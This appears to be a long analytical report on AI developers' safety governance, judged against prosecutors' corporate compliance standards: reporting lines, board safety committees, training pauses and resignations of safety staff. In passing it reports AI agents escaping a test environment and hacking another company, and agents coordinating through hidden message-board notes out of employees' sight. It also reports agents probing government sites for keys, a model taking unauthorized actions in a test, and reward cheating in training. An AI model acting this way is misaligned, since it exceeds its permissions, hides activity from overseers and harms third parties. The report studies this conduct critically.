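Under the ECCP, prosecutors consider whether a company refused requests for resources, and why. Fortune's report describes repeated refusals, identifies an executive who delivered them, and distinguishes the quarterly budget from flex requests, so investigators would know which records to ask for. It does not establish why the requests were refused. Leike's posts support the claim of a shortage but do not mention particular requests, and Kwon's letter does not discuss refusals. Prosecutors would also have to connect the refusals to a suspected crime, such as misleading investors about the pledge.

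The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent is the closest thing to a comparison for judging whether OpenAI's safety resources were proportionate, but it covers only one team and may leave out safety compute that other teams received. OpenAI's estimate for monitoring shows that one safeguard requires substantial resources, but not how much went to the rest of its safety work.

Anthropic's 6 percent is a ratio from the company itself, but it covers only one week. In the TD Bank case, prosecutors could compare several years of budgets. Anthropic would have to publish the same measurement, with the same definition of safety work, over several quarters before anyone could tell whether its safety teams were keeping up with the rest of the company.

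## Who safety teams report to and whether they can stop a release

A safety team can get all the chips it asks for and still be overruled on every release. Under the ECCP, prosecutors therefore ask whom compliance staff report to, and whether the company ever stopped or changed a transaction because those staff raised concerns. For an AI developer, the closest equivalents to a transaction are releasing a model and starting a large training run.

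### Published arrangements at five companies

This table's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from safety frameworks the companies published in 2025. The description of Anthropic's approval procedure comes from the version of its policy in force that year. These details may have changed since.

| Company | Who leads safety, and under whom | Access to the board | Who approves a release | Who can overrule |
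| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Saachi Jain (interim), under Mia Glaese, under research chief Mark Chen | A board committee oversees safety and can demand reports | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group | The board committee |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, a post co-founder Jared Kaplan took in October 2024 | The officer must tell the board about serious breaches of the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board |
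| Google DeepMind | Several research and responsibility leaders | None set out in the framework | Internal councils of senior staff | Senior management |
| Meta | No single head named in the framework | None set out in the framework | A group of senior leaders | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular risks | None set out in the framework | Not specified | Elon Musk |

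At every company that names an approver, executives or senior staff make the first decision, and only OpenAI and Anthropic give directors a written role. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes, and Musk controls SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026. Either could replace directors who sided with a safety chief, so a right to speak to the board would be worth less at Meta and xAI than elsewhere.

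Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends whether to go ahead, but its recommendation does not bind the chief executive. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, reported in 2025 that OpenAI had put all its safety governance under this group, with Sandhini Agarwal as chair. Agarwal left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). If she was still the chair, the group lost its chair a few weeks before OpenAI had to decide how dangerous its next model, Astra, was.

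### OpenAI's July 2026 reorganization

On July 10, 2026, Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganization meant to integrate the company's safety and research teams. Chen had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Glaese, the head of alignment. Glaese's title changed from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

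Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024. His work included testing models for dangerous abilities (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the week the news came out. By the company's own account, the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models.

Stan counts the July change as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead, so the safety teams may not have been very independent of research before July either. A prosecutor would need the organization charts from before and after the change.

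In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). OpenAI still had a head of preparedness in July, whom it had hired earlier in the year (Engadget, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Both accounts might be true, because a company can keep a team's name and leader while moving most of its testers elsewhere. Staff lists from June and August would show whether the same people were still testing for the same dangers.

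OpenAI also disclosed that month that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff said at a security conference in August that the AI agents had worked together for months before the hack, leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know about. Most of this happened before the reorganization, so the reorganization cannot explain how the problem began.

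### Whether safety should sit inside research

Chen's main argument for the merger was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

There is a good technical argument for putting safety teams inside research. Developers train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. If the reward is badly designed, the model may learn to cheat. A safety team that first sees the finished model can delay its release, but by then the model has already learned the bad habit. A team inside research can change the reward before training starts. Events that summer give the argument some support. Nolan (2026) reports in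 *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both OpenAI and Anthropic traced their incidents partly to the environments in which they ran this kind of training. OpenAI also gave its safety teams to someone who knew the subject, since Glaese had led alignment work herself.

The argument against the merger is that reviewers now answer to the person whose work they review. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter commentary, points out that Glaese reports to Chen, and considers this structure more important than the number of safety leaders who have left. If Jain's team found a fault that would delay a model by a month, Jain would report it to Glaese, whose own researchers may have caused it, and Glaese would report it to Chen, who is responsible for getting the model trained. Either of them could tone down the warning, perhaps sincerely, before it reached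 Altman or the board. Chen cites short release cycles as a reason for closer coordination, but they also make a month's delay more painful for the head of research.

Both arguments could be right, but for different staff. Researchers who design safer training probably need to work alongside the researchers who train the models, while staff who decide whether a finished model is safe enough could report to someone else. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, already requires a similar separation, because the executive who monitors the company's risk management must not run research or product development. Glaese hardly fits that description, but OpenAI may have given the monitoring job to another executive.

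An American prosecutor would probably not treat the merger as damning in itself. The ECCP doesn't prescribe a structure, and Chen's memo gave a reason for the merger when it happened, which helps OpenAI more than a reason its lawyers supply later. In the Boeing case, prosecutors gave credit for a reporting line that ran through the chief engineer instead of the business units. Outsiders can't tell whether Chen is more like Boeing's chief engineer or the head of a business unit, because they lack facts such as whether his pay depends on release dates.

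The reporting line also matters less if safety staff can report directly to the board, as the Sentencing Guidelines' direct-reporting condition requires for compliance chiefs. So it would help OpenAI if Jain had that authority in writing and had used it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, days after the company disbanded the Superalignment team. The directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman led it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"*. Altman was also the chief executive, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made it an independent committee that could stop a release, and Altman left it, as The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* reports. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University,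 became its chair.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the restructuring. They agreed not to oppose it on conditions that included these:

- on safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders
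- the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it
- the committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, and may attend the corporation's board meetings as an observer
- within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, must not be directors of the corporation

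OpenAI made these commitments to two state law enforcement officials, so they are harder to change than a safety framework, which a company can rewrite when it likes. They also go further than anything at the other four companies. Under the second condition, OpenAI cannot defend a release just by showing that it followed its own framework, because the committee could still have stopped the model.

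On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. While at OpenAI, which he left in 2021, he helped develop the training of language models from human feedback. The one-year deadline passed seven weeks after his appointment, in late October. His appointment would have helped OpenAI meet the fourth condition if he stayed off the corporation's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

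That statement could make it hard for OpenAI to argue in a later case that its directors had no reason to look closely at a warning from safety staff, because one of those directors had published it on the day he joined.

The committee has the final say on OpenAI's model releases, including Astra's in early September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch. There is no public record of the committee blocking anything. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays until the company put safeguards in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Сизов notes that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents when Christiano joined. If the committee has never blocked a release,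 its minutes would probably show whether it was getting safe models or approving whatever it received.

Its power also depends on what management tells it. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, and accused Altman of withholding information from directors for years, according to Fortune (2024). Taylor, by then the board's chair, replied that an outside law firm's review had found the earlier board did not fire Altman over product safety or security. That finding doesn't contradict Toner's account of the launch. The committee's chair now has a right to observe the corporation's board meetings, which partly addresses the problem, but an observer hears only what management brings to them.

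### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its trust

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force in 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive jointly approved training and release decisions. The officer also had to make sure the safety work had enough resources, received staff reports of possible breaches, and had to notify the board of any that posed a serious risk. Of the AI safety posts described here, this one has duties closest to a chief compliance officer's.

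Kaplan is less independent in the post because he is also Anthropic's chief science officer and, as a co-founder, has a large financial stake in the company's success. Glaese has much the same conflict at OpenAI. Kaplan can refuse his chief executive more easily because a co-founder has more standing than a vice president, but he also has more to lose from a delay.

Anthropic's board is unusual because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects some of the directors. Anthropic designed the trust so that it could eventually elect a majority. The trustees cannot stop a release, so their influence over any one model is indirect. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

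### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities surpassed its capacity to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic argues in its new policy that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped to add protections while others carried on without them. Kaplan made a similar case to TIME, which reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

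This argument is reasonable, because a careful developer that drops out of the race does leave it to careless ones. But an exception for competition makes the rule much harder for a safety officer to enforce when commercial pressure is greatest. Under the old policy, the officer could say that the company had promised to stop, but now the officer has to win an argument, mostly with people who want to continue, about whether Anthropic is ahead and how likely a catastrophe is. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has given it some of the same freedom by allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

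In a statement of November 18, 2026, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), they accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cite the February decision. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

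The statement is weak evidence about Anthropic's safety staff. Most signers had no access to the company, and they range from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they may have signed for different reasons. Prosecutors would learn more from the company's own file on the February change. Under the earlier policy, amendments had to be proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer and approved by the board in consultation with the trust. That process should have left a record of who objected. The change would be poor evidence of fraud because Anthropic announced it, so investors who had relied on the old promise learned of its withdrawal at the same time as everyone else.

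Anthropic paused anyway a few months later. Around the start of September, it said it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. According to Nolan, the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

On August 14, however, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If the training pause began soon after the incidents, it was still under way or had only just ended when Anthropic said this. Both statements could be accurate, since a company can pause while it installs the safeguards that make a longer pause unnecessary. An investigator would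 still ask who knew about the pause when Anthropic published the report.

### What led to OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on August 18, 2026. Forlini describes it as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety.

The two main reasons OpenAI gave were the Hugging Face breach and evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. The framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards. Altman gave the journalist Alex Heath a third reason, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". According to The Deep View, he also said that no single incident had caused the decision and that the most powerful models were advancing faster than expected.

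The order of events suggests that the breach started the slowdown, although the framework helps explain why many Astra workloads stayed paused afterwards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on July 30, reports Altman saying that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The company did not conclude that Astra might be at the Critical level until August 7. This order is not certain proof, because Altman may have meant a narrower measure. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI halted runs in its research systems that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked them one by one before letting them resume.

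The reason for the pause matters when judging how much power safety staff had. If the framework required it, a rule that safety staff helped to write and apply stopped a valuable project. If executives acted because their models had just hacked another company, they were responding to an emergency, as most companies would.

OpenAI has not named the person who decided on the pause, and its announcement says only that "we" slowed down. Altman defended the pause in public, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters on it. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes such decisions, so Altman or someone acting for him most likely ordered it. Nothing public shows that safety staff or the board's committee demanded the pause. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at the August security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down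 research to enhance security", so the decision had reached staff before OpenAI announced it.

Employees may have indirectly influenced the pauses. More than 1,100 staff of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in late July, and Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the staff's main leverage was the threat of resigning, which works only as long as the company needs them.

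刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that online commenters suspected labs could use safety to explain away disappointing training runs. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a run was stopped for safety or for poor results, but the company's training records could show which. If the models' scores were still rising when the run stopped, poor performance would be an unlikely explanation. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so customers may have noticed little.

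Along with the pause, OpenAI introduced a rule that gives safety staff more direct power. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They don't have to persuade an executive first, and the burden of proof is on those who want to continue. However, "expected to" is weaker than "must", and research staff share the decision. Every alarm should still leave a timestamped log. If 40 alarms remained unresolved after 30 minutes and the teams paused only five of the runs, a prosecutor could show that the teams rarely followed the rule.

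OpenAI paused training again on September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal government websites. In one, agents found "developer keys" for access to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That condition leaves the decision entirely to OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already criticized the earlier pauses for this, telling Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

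### Releases that companies delayed

OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August and released it about four weeks after saying it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. During that time the company was rewriting the framework that contained the Critical threshold. The most useful records would be the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, Altman's decision and the board committee's review, each with the version of the framework in force that day. They would be good evidence of a working control if they show that OpenAI added the safeguards the old version required, but evidence that the control did not work if they show that OpenAI relaxed those requirements before the release.

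Other delays are harder to credit to safety staff. In 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, and Altman said the company needed more time to run safety checks and review high-risk areas. It was the second postponement, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely shelved a chatbot for adult content after employees and investors raised concerns about its social and ethical risks. SQ Magazine reports that the company also wanted to concentrate on its main products. The objections may therefore have succeeded partly because the project had become expendable.

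The public record is probably biased against the companies. Nobody has much reason to tell a journalist that a safety team found a fault and the developers fixed it the same week, but someone may tell one that an executive overruled the team.

### Cases in which safety staff or testers lost

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In its account the following month, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because users in trials liked it. It called this the wrong decision. This admission is strong evidence that the company overruled a warning. But the warning was vague, and OpenAI said it would treat such problems as reasons to block future launches, which a prosecutor would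 have to weigh in its favor.

In another case, a company bypassed its reviewers, so they had no chance to stop the release. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed AI products recommended against launching the chatbot Bard, the New York Times reported the following month. Their director reportedly removed the recommendation from the review document and played down the risks. She replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks, and that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment like Bard should go ahead. Drafts of the document would settle much of this dispute by showing what each person wrote and when. The review took place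 before Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023, so it is weak evidence about the current councils.

Some of these documents are already public in a case involving Meta. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit. According to the filing, Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to AI companions even though safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. Meta said the state had picked out documents to create an inaccurate picture. Messages from the time are better evidence than what former employees remember years later, and these concern the chief executive, so no higher manager could have corrected the decision. But the state chose which messages to file, so a prosecutor would want the complete exchange, including any reasons Zuckerberg gave.

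## Departures from safety teams and what those who left have said

Some safety staff who lost arguments like these resigned, and several explained why in public. Prosecutors may be able to use the number of departures to show that a team was losing people unusually fast. Even one former employee may also be able to testify about what executives knew.

### Resignations and closed teams since 2024

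This table lists the best-known voluntary departures and team closures from February 2024 to October 2026. It leaves out dismissals, including those at OpenAI in October 2026. A dash marks details missing from news coverage at the time.

| Date | Person or team | Stated reason | Company's reply | Next employer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feb 2024 | William Saunders, Superalignment researcher, OpenAI | None at first | — | — |
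| Apr 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher, OpenAI | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Proud of its safety record | AI Futures Project, which he founded |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist, OpenAI | A personal project | Altman praised him | Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-head of Superalignment, OpenAI | Disagreement over priorities | Altman and Brockman promised to step up safety work | Anthropic |
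| May 2024 | Superalignment team, OpenAI | — | Moved the work into other research teams | — |
| Aug 2024 | John Schulman, co-founder, OpenAI | To concentrate on alignment | Altman thanked him | Anthropic |
| Oct 2024 | Miles Brundage, senior adviser, and his AGI Readiness team, OpenAI | Independence and freedom to publish | Supported his decision | A nonprofit he founded |
| Nov 2024 | Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety, OpenAI | Wanted something new | Thanked her | Thinking Machines Lab |
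| Nov 2024 | Rosie Campbell, policy researcher, OpenAI | Saw no place to continue her work | — | Eleos AI |
| Nov 2024 | Steven Adler, safety researcher, OpenAI | Alarm at the pace of the AI race | — | Independent |
| Late 2025 | Andrea Vallone, head of a safety research team, OpenAI | — | — | Anthropic |
| Jan 2026 | Three safety staff, xAI | — | — | — |
| Feb 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, head of Safeguards Research, Anthropic | Difficulty of acting on his values | Grateful, but he did not run safety as a whole | Planned to study poetry |
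| Feb 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, research scientist, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Ads will not influence answers | — |
| Feb 2026 | Mission Alignment team, OpenAI | — | Routine reorganization | — |
| Jul 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal and Joshua Achiam, OpenAI | — | — | — |
| Aug 2026 | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, OpenAI | — | — | — |
| Sep 2026 | Jacob Coxon, training researcher, Anthropic | Both his employers were acting irresponsibly | — | — |
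| Oct 2026 | David Robinson, head of safety transparency, OpenAI | Pace and culture | It holds models back when it needs to | — |

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team 16 months after forming it, according to *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), a post on the blog Intelligibberish. This was the company's third safety-related closure in under two years, and Preparedness would be a fourth if the Financial Times is right about it. The post describes a company removing the people responsible for safety. But the closure of Mission Alignment is poor evidence about how well OpenAI tests its models, because the team's job was to explain the company's mission to staff and the public, and most of its members moved to other groups. Achiam, the team's former leader, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and left that July.

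The table is mostly about OpenAI, which has attracted more press than its rivals. Google DeepMind has had no comparable run of public resignations from its safety teams. Nicholas Carlini, who worked in the neighboring field of security, left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 after disagreeing with its leaders about his kind of research. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to product work. In October 2025 it also cut jobs in the group that checked its products against privacy rules, saying that automated systems could do much of the checking. Although that group was a compliance function in the ordinary sense, the cuts got far less attention than the resignation of a single OpenAI researcher usually does.

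The three people who left xAI in January 2026 included the head of product safety, and they gave no reasons. Two co-founders quit the following month, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, but neither ran a safety team. A company may have few public resignations because its staff are content or because those who leave do so quietly.

### What people who left OpenAI in 2024 described

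Leike and Sutskever, who jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point". He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

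Leike took part in the arguments over priorities and knew about his team's struggle for compute, so he could testify about who refused a request, when, and what reason they gave. His remark about shiny products is a conclusion he drew from this and from what he saw of other teams. A defense lawyer would ask which safety process executives had skipped, and for which product. Leike named neither in his posts, and within two weeks he was working for a competitor.

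Others built on his conclusion. Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, wrote that the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That could be right, but a company can take a risk seriously and still decide, perhaps wrongly, that a different team should handle it.

Sutskever's farewell was much warmer. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was "both safe and beneficial". OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Two people who had run the same team gave nearly opposite public assessments within days of each other.

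Sutskever's post may not have expressed his full opinion. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the company's independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. People leaving a job often write graciously about it, especially if they still own shares, so a prosecutor shouldn't treat a friendly farewell as evidence that all was well.

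Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he had no access to behind-the-scenes events during Altman's firing and return in November 2023, and that he could not speak to the reasons for every resignation. His view that colleagues were "individually giving up" was therefore mostly inference. He had more direct knowledge of a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. His account would be useful evidence if he could identify a paper that they had held back.

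Saunders at first declined to explain his resignation. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* reports that months later Saunders said on a podcast that he hadn't wanted to work for "the Titanic of AI". An investigator can't check that remark, but his September 2024 testimony to a Senate subcommittee was much more specific. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An investigator could use security logs and repair records to confirm or refute this.

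Schulman also went to Anthropic to work on alignment, but he wrote that lack of support at OpenAI was not the reason and that its leaders were committed to investing in the field. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, but he called recent additions to the board "steps in the right direction" for safety and security culture. A lawyer who presented all the 2024 departures as protests would have to explain these two statements.

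### How unusual the 2024 departures were

In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained, a loss of about 14 people, or 47 percent. He had left that April, so he probably relied partly on friends who were still there. In its statement to Goldman, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the number.

Names in the public record support Kokotajlo's count of 14 departures fairly well. Goldman names ten people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo and Saunders bring the total to 12. Cullen O'Keefe of the governance team and Ryan Lowe, an alignment researcher, also left in the first half of the year, which makes 14. But nobody has published a list of the original 30, so these may not be the 14 people Kokotajlo counted. He may also have included two researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that April, in which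 case only 12 of his 14 had resigned.

The binomial distribution gives the chance of losing so many people if each decides independently and has the same probability of leaving. If that probability is 15 percent a year, a team of 30 should lose 4.5 people on average. The chance that it loses 14 or more is

P(X ≥ 14) = Σ C(30, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(30−k), summed from k = 14 to k = 30,

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 30. The answer is 0.0000386, or about one in 26,000.

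The 15 percent is an assumption, since OpenAI does not publish its turnover. The next table shows how the result changes with a higher ordinary turnover rate and with fewer departures. Ten is the number of leavers Goldman names.

| Departures from a team of 30 | Chance if 15 percent normally leave | Chance if 25 percent normally leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or more | 1 in 104 | 1 in 5 |
| 12 or more | 1 in 1,270 | 1 in 20 |
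| 14 or more | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 122 |

These figures assume that the departures took place over a full year. Kokotajlo described an exodus during 2024, and only about eight months of that year had passed by late August. At a rate of 15 percent a year, about 10 percent of a team would leave in eight months, and the chance of 14 or more departures would be about one in 2.4 million.

The departures were not independent, so the calculation doesn't justify concluding that something must have been badly wrong, though a jury that heard the number might think so. OpenAI's safety researchers watched their two leaders resign in the same week, and when Leike left for Anthropic, his former colleagues gained a contact who could hire them.

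If the 30 people instead belonged to ten groups of three, and each group stayed or left together with the same 15 percent chance of leaving, losing 14 people would require five groups to go. The chance of that is about one in 100. With six groups of five, three groups would be enough, and the chance would be about one in 21. The average number of departures is still 4.5 in both cases. Real teams don't divide so neatly, but even moderate clustering makes the one-in-26,000 figure far too small.

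Journalists wrote about this team because so many people had left it, which also makes the figure less striking. If AI companies had 50 teams of this size, all with 15 percent turnover and with members deciding independently whether to leave, the chance that at least one team would lose 14 people in a year would be about one in 520.

Even after the most favorable of these adjustments, OpenAI's departures that year were unusual. A rate near 47 percent is about three times the assumed norm. That gives a prosecutor good reason to investigate, though it doesn't show why the 14 left.

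### The resignations of 2026

The February 2026 resignations are weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. According to Tech Brew (2026), he also described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not identify a decision, a date or a manager, so an investigator would first have to ask him for an example.

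Hitzig's more concrete complaint was about OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, whose users have told it many private things. OpenAI said it would label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig feared that it would later abandon those promises, as she thought Facebook had done with similar ones. Comparing OpenAI's later conduct with its promises would test that prediction. But her complaint concerned how the company makes money, and she did not say that anyone had deprived a safety team of resources or overruled it.

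Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 7. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so a prosecutor should not count his departure as safety team turnover. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

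Coxon could observe how colleagues at two companies talked about risk and what his own projects involved. His statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" is a judgment that depends on how much risk he thinks a responsible company would accept.

Two people still working at Anthropic supported part of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both had reasons not to embarrass their employer, which makes their statements more credible than most parting criticism.

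They confirmed the fear, but not that Anthropic had broken a rule or ignored a particular warning. A prosecutor might use Marks's statement to argue that senior managers knew of the danger, but knowing that a technology may be catastrophic is very different from knowing that a crime is under way. The fact that employees could say this openly also helps Anthropic, since a fraud case requires someone who was deceived.

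### Robinson's account of OpenAI

Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3. He had helped draft the company's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He is not a programmer, and his team worked between the people who built the models and the public, as Josh Marshall explains in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*.

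That position could make him a valuable witness, because whoever edits a safety report may see what the testers first wrote, what managers changed and how much time everyone had. If OpenAI were ever charged with misleading investors about its tests, prosecutors would want to question him about the drafts. In the passages Reuters quotes, though, he criticizes the company's pace and lack of care but does not accuse it of putting false statements in the reports.

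Robinson's central argument is about what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, watching for problems and strengthening its safeguards in response. He calls this trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), citing TechCrunch, quotes him as writing that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". In his view, those failures grow as the models become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

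OpenAI could reply that careful early releases reveal problems laboratory tests would miss, because some appear only when millions of people use a model. That is a good defense of releasing weak models, but it is less persuasive for a model that can break into other companies' computers while still in testing, since the first failure may hurt people who never agreed to take part.

Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a reactor without a meltdown or helping a financial system grow without crashing. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an excitable Chinese account by 新智元, reproduces this passage. His remark is relevant to the ECCP's question about whether compliance staff have the right experience and qualifications. But he can speak only for the people he met, and OpenAI has thousands of employees. A review of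 its personnel files could settle the matter in a few days. Even if he is right, a lack of such experience would not make the staff incompetent, because work in fields like aviation doesn't teach people how to test a language model.

The easiest claim to check in that account concerns an incident after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm without shutting the model down, and a person stopped the training run two and a half hours later. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts covered this alarm and was already in force, staff took five times as long as it allowed. Robinson may have seen this himself or read about it later in an internal report, and a court would treat the two quite differently. Either way, the system's logs would be better evidence than his memory.

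| Subject | What Robinson could know directly | What he concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launches | How much time his team had for 12 safety reports | OpenAI is not taking enough care |
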